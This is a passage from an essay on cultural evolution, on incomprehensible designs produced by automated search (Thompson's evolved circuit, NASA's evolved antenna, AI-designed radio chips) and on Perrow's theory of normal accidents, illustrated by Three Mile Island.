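| A new use for a drug, found by machine search | Low | Directed | Top-down |

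Rathkopf gives two examples of the extreme corners of the diagram. One is the pronunciation of a word, which can drift so slowly that speakers don't notice the change, let alone intend it. The other is a mathematician looking for a proof, who typically knows what each step is for and controls the whole attempt. Rathkopf does not place the recipe, but its position on two of the axes is fairly clear, since no single cook knew exactly which steps made the flour digestible and nothing suggests that any authority laid down the procedure. Its position on the search axis is a guess, because whoever first mixed the flour with ash, which turned out to be one of the crucial steps, may have spilled the ash or may have been trying to improve the taste.

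Rathkopf imagines a company that uses machine learning to look for new uses for cancer drugs, and discovers that a drug for pancreatic cancer also helps prevent dementia. The company chose the goal and the program searched the data exhaustively, so chance played little part, but nobody yet knows how the drug protects the brain. He contrasts this with a real discovery by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. They understood a great deal, but a chance crack in one of their glass slides led them to find cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines.

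The company understands its drug about as well as the Australian cooks understood their cooking. It knows what it was looking for and can repeat its search. But without further trials, it cannot predict which patients the drug won't work for, or which change to the molecule would make it safer. A person can choose both the goal and the method of a search and still be unable to explain the result.

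### From blind copying to deliberate design

Dennett's history follows a path across this diagram. At the start, all cultural change lay near the Darwinian corner. Words settled in human brains unnoticed, somewhat as bacteria settled in the human gut, and occasionally a habit of making certain sounds helped people, perhaps in hunting. As people became better at imitation, they accumulated more memes and combined them into larger structures that served as tools for thinking. These tools let them reflect on their own thoughts, then criticize inherited customs, and finally design new ones. Rathkopf calls the part about language well-informed but speculative.

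Darwin's discussion of animal breeding supplies the intermediate steps. Natural selection requires no mind. Early farmers practiced what Darwin called unconscious selection, favoring some animals over others without planning to create a breed. Modern breeders select methodically, with a goal. Dennett thinks that people came to select memes in much the same way, and that some are far better at it than others, with Bach as his example of a master.

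The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 1997 that selection among memes cannot explain culture because too much of it shows signs of rational decisions. Dennett replies that selection and reason are opposite ends of a continuum, not rivals, and that people who design something on purpose use words and ideas that blind copying supplied long before. He adds that the victors write the history of invention and leave out the mistakes, which makes progress look more insightful than it was. According to Lewens, Darwin took a similar view. In *The Descent of Man* he used natural selection to explain how early humans came to care for their families and tribes, but he explained later improvements in moral rules by language, experience and reasoning instead.

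This answers Pinker, but it makes Dennett's theory hard to test. Rathkopf complains that Dennett treats natural selection as a process in which almost everything interesting is free to vary. Dennett counts a slip of the tongue as a very Darwinian change and a planned invention as a barely Darwinian one, so it is hard to see what invention could count against the theory. Stuart Ritchie, reviewing the book, wondered what a scientist of memes would do all day. The *Journal of Memetics* started in 1997 and closed in 2005 because it had too few papers to publish.

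The complaint about the diagram is fair, since the diagram classifies changes and predicts nothing. But researchers can measure where a case lies on one of its axes, as Derex and Harris did when they tested what people understood about wheels and bows. Godfrey-Smith considers where a case lies to be the important question. If people understand enough to choose well, good designs can accumulate without selection, and researchers can find out by observation how much people understand.

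At Santa Fe, Dennett thought that culture had become less Darwinian, and the psychologist Susan Blackmore disagreed. In her view, technology has made copying more exact, and automated search is starting to replace the supposedly intelligent designer. Richerson also strongly disagreed with Dennett. He described Silicon Valley as a Darwinian pressure cooker, where engineers recombine old designs and ruthless markets determine which succeed. Dennett replied that this was methodical selection, because the engineers' preconceptions, good and bad, narrow what they try, and people actively test the products for quality.

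Lee makes a similar objection about software. Dennett's example of top-down design is a program that controls an elevator, in which an engineer has provided for every contingency. Lee agrees that some software is like this, but thinks that Wikipedia, Facebook and banking systems are not, because they came out of decades of revision and many failures. Dennett also describes the internet as intelligently designed. Lee points out that the American defense research agency ARPA paid for a few of its basic protocols, which followed many failed experiments, and that ARPA had little to do with web pages or search engines. Programmers now build largely by combining modules that other people wrote. In a later essay, *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee says that he spent most of 40 years believing his programs were entirely his own creations, but now regards engineers as "agents of mutation".

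Lee is persuasive about where large systems come from. Nobody planned the internet as it now exists, so it belongs well below the elevator controller on the axis of control. How well people comprehend it is a separate question. A programmer who borrows a module can often read it or ask the person who wrote it, while a Breton boatbuilder had no such way to learn why the sea sank some boats and not others. But there may be nobody who understands how all the modules behave together. If Lee is right, culture never moved as far towards deliberate design as Dennett supposes, and the recent turn back is smaller than it looks.

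### Post-intelligent design

Dennett calls the period of deliberate design the age of intelligent design, and thinks it is only a few thousand years old. He believes an age of "post-intelligent design" is now beginning, because designers have learned that evolution does some things better than they can. His examples include deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He says scientists now put data into black boxes and get a good answer out, with "no idea how it got there". Rathkopf describes this as the re-Darwinizing of parts of culture. He mentions that engineers have designed car bodies with algorithms whose choices they cannot fully explain.

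On Dennett's own diagram, though, these cases sit in a different place from early culture. People chose the goal of winning at Go, and the program searched for good moves far more systematically than any chain of imitators could. Control and search stay high while comprehension falls, as with the imaginary drug. "Blind selection" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what has returned, because the people in charge know what they want to achieve, even though they don't understand how the result works. The third premise requires only this loss of comprehension. Directed search may even make the loss more serious, because a fast, systematic search can produce more designs in a week than anyone could study in a year. Boudry and Friederich apply Darwinian spaces to AI itself and ask how far its evolution escapes human control.

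Tim Tyler, a defender of memetics whose blog includes *Panmemetics?* (2019), thinks the idea of post-intelligent design is a mistake. He argues that when scientists use a black box they don't understand, there may still be comprehension in the system, because the machine may understand what is going on. Tyler sees machine intelligence as more and better intelligence, and expects people to use it to manage complex systems rather than give up on understanding them.

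Nothing in the definition of comprehension excludes a machine. Dennett formed his view in the years of AlphaGo, which could play Go but could not discuss it. A program that can explain a design, predict where it will fail and change it deliberately passes the same tests as a human engineer. If people can follow the program's explanation, the artifact is intelligible to them too. The difficult case is a design that the program comprehends but people cannot follow even with its help. The program would have foresight, but people would still have to judge both the design and the program's understanding by outward results. Dennett fears that they will overestimate that understanding and hand over authority too soon.

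### Without the word "meme"

Dennett defends the word "meme" mostly on practical grounds. Boyd and Richerson prefer "cultural variant", but he expects people to translate any substitute back into "meme". He also notes that biologists kept the word "gene" after its strict definition had loosened. Godfrey-Smith expects "meme" to survive in informal descriptions of changes that people barely comprehend, but not in serious theory. Rathkopf would reserve it mainly for cases where comprehension is low and copying is strict.

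*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three theories of culture. The broadest holds only that cultural items become more or less common over time. A selectional theory adds that some items spread because they suit local needs better. A replicative theory also holds that items make copies of themselves much as genes do. Premise 3 of the argument needs only a selectional theory, because it requires makers to try variants, keep what works and build on it, and they can do this whether or not the variants are memes.

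Sperber's objection about copying is also much weaker for machine search than for cooking. A guest may bake her own sponge instead of her host's, but a computer that keeps a successful design copies it exactly, including the parts whose purpose nobody knows. In this respect, the case for selection without comprehension is stronger for recent technology than for the traditional techniques that Dennett and Henrich based it on.

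The researchers at Santa Fe, Sperber among them, also agreed that people benefit from inherited skills and institutions far more than any individual understands, and that customs can persist even when they harm the people who follow them. Neither point depends on memes. Dennett's claim about the direction of history is less secure. In 2014 he called present civilization "a volatile mix" of the two trends, and asked whether any investigation could show which was stronger. AlphaGo and the black boxes show that people sometimes rely on results they cannot explain, but a few examples cannot show how much of technology is now used this way, or whether the share is growing.

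## Devices found by automated search

Engineers usually keep a design understandable by breaking it into parts that a person can understand one at a time, restricting how the parts can affect one another, and using each finished part as a single piece of something larger. Thompson (1996) writes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* that without such restrictions, a circuit designer would have to consider the detailed interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at every stage, which is impractical.

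In automated search, a computer generates many variants of a design, scores each by how well it performs, and keeps the best. Nobody has to understand the design along the way. If a variant scores slightly higher because all its parts interfere with one another, the search keeps it over one with separate parts. By default, the search also doesn't favor standard components or avoid physical side effects, such as stray electric fields, that a human designer would try to suppress. People can build such preferences into the score or the set of allowed designs, but only if they think to do so.

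### The evolutionary algorithm

The kind of search closest to Darwin's theory is the evolutionary algorithm. It repeats a short loop:

1. Vary: copy existing designs with small random changes, and perhaps combine pieces of two designs.
2. Score: build or simulate each variant and measure how well it does the job.
3. Keep: let the variants with high scores supply the next round, and discard most of the others.
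4. Repeat until the best design is good enough or stops improving.

An evolutionary algorithm meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. It can select for even a tiny advantage because it can rank every variant, whereas the sea removed only the Breton boats that failed badly.

### Thompson's circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbors and combine them in simple ways. A string of 1,800 bits described the circuit.

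The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the tones, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than a hundred thousand times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

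The search began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency, and added up the output voltage over the length of each tone. It then calculated a score:

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored higher the more its responses to the two tones differed. Thompson chose the nearly equal constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, such circuits scored just well enough that the search got stuck on them. Earlier experiments had failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

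The computer formed each new generation by keeping the best string unchanged and breeding 49 others, favoring parents with high scores. Most offspring combined parts of two parents, and offspring had 2.7 random changes on average. In the first generation, the best circuit put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was basically copying its input. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks, and worked on another project in the meantime.

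Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values, and released any cell whose loss made the circuit worse. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them still made the circuit perform worse. One didn't send its own result to any other cell, yet fixing it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers intended the cells to act as logic gates, which are either on or off, but the evolved circuit used the physical behavior of its transistors without keeping to those two states.

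The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During the search the chip had been at 31°C, give or take five degrees. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered to the wrong value a small part of the time. When he loaded the circuit into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model. These failures were partial, and in the new region 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

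Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, because a search makes a design robust only to the conditions it is scored under. Machine-made designs can be less fragile. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes computer-designed microwave devices that perform well despite small variations in manufacturing.

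Thompson later analyzed the circuit again with a colleague, and they explained much of it. The output changed only when a high pulse of the tone ended, and within 200 nanoseconds it took the value that matched the pulse's length. The cells that had seemed disconnected lay on or beside the paths of important signals and slightly altered their timing. But the circuit settled into a fixed state about 20 nanoseconds after a pulse began, and they could find no activity during the rest of the pulse, so it was hard to see how the circuit could register whether the pulse was long or short. Neither a simulated version nor one they built from separate small chips worked. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost electric charge during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

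Even a partial explanation of the circuit was useful. The search tested each candidate for only five seconds at a time, so it could not have detected a fault that takes a month to appear. The analysis showed that the circuit returns to the same fixed state at every pulse, which makes such a fault very unlikely.

This circuit fits the first premise better than manioc or the Hadza bow. Its maker could examine the whole design and looked hard for an explanation, yet still did not know how the circuit measured time. However, it was a laboratory demonstration, and nobody relied on it.

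### The ST5 antenna

NASA flew an evolved antenna on Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. Its engineers used two evolutionary algorithms that represented and scored antennas in different ways, and built the best antenna from each. The mission's requirements changed during flight qualification tests, so the engineers adjusted the algorithms, mostly the scoring, and ran them again. Within a month they had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. One of the new designs flew, a short wire with several odd bends that looks like a mangled paper clip.

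Nobody planned those bends, and there may be no good answer to what a particular bend is for. This matters less than it did for Thompson's circuit because an antenna has a simple function. Engineers can measure how strongly it radiates in each direction at the frequencies the mission will use, and they can test it before launch by shaking, heating and cooling it. They also know the laws of electromagnetism that govern it. Thompson's circuit relied on an effect that nobody had identified, so nobody could be sure which conditions to test.

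The change of requirements also shows how people can manage without the third kind of comprehension, the ability to change a thing on purpose. NASA's engineers did not need to know which bend to alter, because they could change the score used in the search and run it again. This works if people can express what they want in numbers and have the resources to repeat the search and the tests.

### Training a neural network

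A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might take the brightness of each pixel in a photograph and output the probabilities that the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a bus. Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is above zero. The weights determine what the network does, and the largest networks have many billions of them.

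The weights start out random, and so do the answers. The makers supply examples with correct answers and a formula, called the loss, that gives a higher number the worse the network's answers are. For each batch of examples, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

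After many such steps, the network can often label photographs that were not among its examples. Unlike a random mutation, each step is in a direction that the computer has calculated will improve the network. But the loss usually depends only on the network's answers, so training still selects by results and does not reward arrangements of weights that people can understand.

The makers of a neural network know the training procedure completely. They wrote the program, chose the examples and the loss, and can print out every weight. But they don't know how the weights work together to produce an answer. In Wiener's checkers program, the programmer chose the factors, so anyone could look up how much piece mobility counted. In a neural network, the factors come out of training. They have no names, a single unit may contribute to several of them, and the effect of one weight depends on many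 others. Researchers can identify some of these factors by studying the trained network.

A trained network is arithmetic, so a copy on another computer gives practically the same answers. This makes it easier to study than Thompson's circuit, which depended on unknown properties of a particular chip. The network's makers have all the facts about how it is put together and lack only an explanation that a person could use.

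### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists can also design equipment by adjusting numbers step by step. Colliding black holes send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze space. LIGO, the observatory that first detected these waves, splits a laser beam between two perpendicular four-kilometer arms and compares the light that returns.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better arrangements of a detector's parts. The program represented a detector as a grid of cells, each consisting of a beam splitter or a similar device surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror almost fully transparent amounts to removing it, so the numbers that describe the parts also determine the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 such numbers. The program ran 1,000 searches in parallel,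 adjusting the numbers to lower a loss that depended on the detector's simulated sensitivity. The searches used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

The search found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned future version of LIGO, even after Krenn and colleagues tuned Voyager's settings for each task. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average about four times as sensitive as Voyager. All these comparisons come from simulations.

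The designs looked strange, but Krenn and colleagues worked out how three of them function. They first simplified the designs, for example by setting each mirror or beam splitter to its most or least transparent value and keeping the change if the detector's sensitivity barely fell. Then they looked for groups of parts whose function they recognized. Most of the designs they examined feed the two arms with separate lasers, instead of splitting one laser's beam at the corner. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves in the same way as LIGO's, but it can use weaker lasers and has one less thing to control.

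The design for observing supernovae includes mirrors that weigh ten grams, so the laser beam pushes them noticeably. The light then acts like a spring and amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists had already used such springs in LIGO's layout, and Krenn and colleagues recognized this one as a more general version. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. Krenn and colleagues explain a simplified version of it, which is only half as sensitive as the original.

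Some designs scored well but had flaws that the score did not measure. When the simulation checked too few frequencies, the search returned detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies, so Krenn and colleagues checked 100. Their simplified designs also had unacceptable thermal noise, the tiny jitter that heat causes in a mirror's coating. The score had not included this noise, and they had to optimize the designs again with longer distances between mirrors. These are mild examples of the fourth premise, that what selection favors can differ from what people want. The researchers noticed both problems because they knew what a good detector needs, whether or not they understood the particular design.

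The choice of building blocks also helped. Physicists know how mirrors and beam splitters behave, so they can recognize familiar pieces in an unfamiliar layout.

### Radio chips

Recent radio chips lack that advantage because the search can put metal almost anywhere. These chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, explains that engineers typically start with a known arrangement of functional elements and then tune it.

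Sengupta's group instead has a computer design the metal patterns from scratch. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that engineers still plan the circuit and specify the performance they need. A program trained on many simulations then predicts how a pattern will behave, so the computer can consider thousands of patterns without fully simulating each one. Chips made this way have matched or beaten chips designed by experienced engineers. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the program treated the chip as one system instead of a collection of parts. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the structures, in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*.

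Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, get similar results without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes their search, which resembles Thompson's. The computer divides as many as seven layers of metal into pixels. It starts from a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. After each change it simulates the circuit, and it keeps the change only if performance improves. One component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, far too many to examine systematically.

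A commercial factory has made these chips, and they work. In one amplifier for 5G frequencies, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages perform very well together. Knowing what each stage does would therefore not be enough to explain the amplifier. Chenna told Gruet that they have no explanation so far for why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed such chips by hand for nearly 30 years, cannot explain why they work either.

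Part of the difficulty may be that the patterns are so sensitive to small changes. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding a single pixel of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. Neural networks that predict a pattern's behavior can miss such jumps, so Saha and colleagues use a full physics simulation to guide their search and check the result. An engineer judging a pattern by eye would probably miss the jumps too.

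### Unfamiliar or unintelligible?

Experts may find a design baffling simply because they have never seen anything like it. If researchers can make sense of it by studying it, as they did with three of the gravitational-wave detectors, the design is unfamiliar rather than unintelligible. The strangeness of a layout is a poor guide to whether people can understand the design, since Thompson's puzzling circuit was built on a tidy grid of ordinary cells.

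The radio chips fall between those detectors and Thompson's circuit. Engineers know the relevant physics, and a simulator can predict what any single change would do, so the chips pass one of the three tests of comprehension with a computer's help. They fail the other two, because nobody can explain why a pattern works or tell without trying which pixel to change. But Chenna and Hashemi both said only that they have no explanation yet, and neither described a long attempt to find one like the analysis of Thompson's circuit. There may be no explanation shorter than the full calculation of the electric and magnetic fields, but the evidence so far shows only that nobody has found one.

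Saha and colleagues point out that many different layouts can produce nearly the same response, so engineers can search for one they can interpret. The Princeton group's software has one mode that optimizes for performance and another that produces more conventional layouts, which are easier to analyze and debug.

Choosing a readable design may mean giving something up, as it did with the neutron-star detector. A company that insisted on layouts its engineers could explain might have to sell a larger or less efficient chip. Chenna's chips are smaller and better than conventional ones, and he puts the price of chip area at between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimeter. Design work now takes expert teams six months to a year, and Hashemi expects it to take two weeks or less. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025)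 announced a $10 million effort by government and industry, led by Sengupta, to automate the design of such chips.

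## Normal accidents: when small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw

Engineers choose every pump, valve and gauge in a nuclear power plant, and somebody can explain what each one does, unlike the parts of Thompson's evolved circuit. But the plant can still baffle everyone in the control room when several small failures interact in a way nobody there has thought about. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the result a normal accident. He developed the idea in a paper for the commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

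Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* begins with the observation that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures contain errors and operators make mistakes, so designers add alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more failures interact in a way that defeats these precautions, and if the system reacts quickly, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Such an accident may be very rare, but Perrow calls it "normal" because the system's structure makes it inescapable.

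### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, says that no single operator of such a system can immediately foresee what a given action will do. Several features make a system complex in this sense. One part may serve several others, so that they all fail with it. Operators may have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. If a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in one stage can show up as a wrong temperature elsewhere. In a linear system, by contrast, parts affect one another in a familiar sequence.

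Tight coupling is the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and only one method will achieve the goal. If something breaks, the operators can use only the substitutes the designers thought to provide. A disturbance in one part therefore spreads to other parts before anyone can intervene.

In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. Once he had separated them, he could draw a chart with two axes, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling.

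An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end, and managers can usually stop the line while someone fixes it. A dam is also linear, because engineers can understand what is happening when part of it fails. But it is tightly coupled, so they may be unable to keep the failure from spreading. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its members affect one another in many unplanned ways, some of them welcome, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected normal accidents in systems of this kind.

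A system's position on Perrow's chart can change. Perrow considers the jet engine less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled when technology made it possible to keep aircraft on separate, narrow routes. He also lists "limited understanding" as a feature of complex systems, so complexity in his sense depends partly on what people know, as intelligibility does.

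### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water that circulated through the core under high pressure. In the steam generators, this water heated the "feedwater" in a separate circuit, turning it into steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which normally held both water and steam, kept the pressure in the first circuit steady.

Early on March 28, 1979, the feedwater stopped flowing at Three Mile Island. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), thinks the probable cause was a faulty valve that let water into the purification equipment. The turbine shut down and emergency pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. The plant had between 1,000 and 2,000 valves, and its staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time.

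Without feedwater, steam generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes. The reactor's own water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

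Relief valves like this one had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once before in the same unit. After that earlier failure, the plant installed a control-room light to show the valve's position. But the light showed only which command the valve had received. On March 28 that command was to close, so the light indicated that the valve was closed. The operators could also have checked the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so unusual readings from the pipe were weak evidence that it was stuck open. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

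An emergency system, high-pressure injection, automatically began pumping water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. This was normally reliable, but the pressure had fallen so far that water around the fuel was boiling. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the core was running short. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could damage the plant. So they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

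The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection running, even with the relief valve stuck open. Instead, more than half of the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

The evidence in the control room supported the decision, though it looks foolish in hindsight. More than 100 alarms had gone off, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. The computer that printed the alarms ran an hour and a half behind and jammed at one point. When a spike in pressure appeared and vanished, the operators blamed a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, shared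 the operators' fear of an overfull pressurizer. After the accident, the company told plants to keep the injection running in such cases. A few months later this instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the company changed it to something closer to the old one.

Perrow counts four failures and thinks the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Engineers knew how the relief valve worked and what happens when water boils around nuclear fuel, but nobody in the control room knew how the valve, the light, the boiling and the pressurizer were affecting one another at that moment. One supervisor testified that "we knew we were experiencing something different", but that they had based each decision on something familiar. On the three tests of comprehension, the operators could explain many readings one at a time, could not predict how the plant would respond to less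 water, and did harm with the change they made on purpose.

Operators could not have learned every such combination of failures in advance. In a plant with 1,000 valves, there are 499,500 pairs of valves that could both be in the wrong position, and about 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations would be harmless, but nobody could check them all, and valves are only one kind of part. Operators therefore trained for accidents that the designers had anticipated, which usually had one main cause.

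Three Mile Island differs from the pencil because the plant's parts strongly affected one another. It also differs from the radio chips, because investigators could later explain what had happened, using a log accurate to a tenth of a second. The plant was therefore not an unintelligible artifact in the sense of the first premise, but the explanation came too late to save the core, which is the delay that worried Wiener. The accident supports the fifth premise, about harm that people cannot foresee or correct in time, and extends it to machines whose every part somebody understands.

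### Why safety devices can add risk

The misleading light was itself a precaution. Perrow argues that alarms and backups often make a system more complex, so they prevent some accidents but make others possible. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never fully recovered.

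Backups work best when they fail independently. Suppose a pump fails on one occasion in 100. If a second pump fails equally often and for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one occasion in 10,000. But suppose something such as a flood or a maintenance mistake also disables both at once on one occasion in 1,000. The chance of losing both is then about 11 in 10,000. The common cause accounts for nearly all of that, so a third pump in the same room would hardly help.

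A backup can also make people careless. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first failed. The first ring's failure led to the second's, and the crew died.

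Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies safety, and her colleagues agree with Perrow about backups but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that engineers have other ways to make a system safe. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or give each cable a plug that fits only the right socket. Such measures often simplify a system. People can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing its cause. For example, a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink.

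This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but it is weaker where the danger comes from the thing people want, such as a reactor's heat. Leveson and her colleagues admit that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Perrow cites Canadian reactors, which reportedly tolerate more mistakes than American ones but produce power less efficiently. Slack may thus cost a company money even if it is never used.

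### Two demands on management

According to Perrow, complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favors central control, because someone with a view of the whole system must decide quickly and everyone else must follow. In a complex system, only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a small, strange failure, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of management, and Perrow thinks it may be impossible to provide them at once. He found that the managers of risky systems usually leaned too far towards central control.

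If an accident could kill hundreds of people, he wanted society to abandon the technology, run it on a smaller scale, or redesign it with simpler interactions and more slack. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recommends building systems out of modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Engineers can also test each module separately, but automated search tends to produce designs without such divisions.

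### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which did dangerous work with few accidents. These included two American aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. In their view, such organizations give safety priority, train constantly, learn from near misses, and solve Perrow's dilemma by shifting authority. Bosses make the decisions in ordinary times, but in a crisis the people who know the equipment best can act on their own judgment.

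The online essay *High reliability organizations* lists five rules that Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew from this work. One is to avoid extreme simplification, such as treating an odd event as a familiar and harmless one. NASA managers broke this rule in 2003, when foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch and they treated the strike like the many earlier ones that had done no serious harm. *Columbia* broke up on its return. The operators at Three Mile Island had made a similar mistake with the pressure spike.

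It is less clear how to recognize such an organization. Roberts proposed counting the times it could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization would qualify, since one could imagine a catastrophe every second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They add that landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous compared with many other high-risk activities.

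A more damaging objection is that the organizations in these studies were not complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a plane. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". By contrast, engineers had watched foam fall from the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades without fully understanding why. NASA had also granted more than 3,000 waivers for the shuttle's most critical components, which let it fly with unresolved problems.

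If this objection is right, the high-reliability studies support Perrow more than they refute him. They show that skill and discipline can make dangerous work safe where people understand the technology and have time to react. But rehearsing every emergency it knows about protects a crew less against a combination of failures it has never imagined.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He expected the military to do well by the standards of the high-reliability school, but found that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Perrow summarizes two of Sagan's reasons. People in large organizations have limited time and attention, so chance often determines which solutions get applied to which problems. Groups within the organization also protect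 their own interests, which makes them reluctant to report mistakes and learn from them.

One near miss of this kind occurred in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Nobody could reasonably have predicted this coincidence. However, Leveson and colleagues point out that the many near misses Sagan describes may show how lucky the world has been, or that the defenses worked, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. To decide, a researcher would have to know how many near misses to expect for each disaster.

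### Accidents whose causes somebody knew

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that Three Mile Island, the case that prompted the theory, was not a normal accident. He blames poor management, especially the failure to act on earlier warnings.

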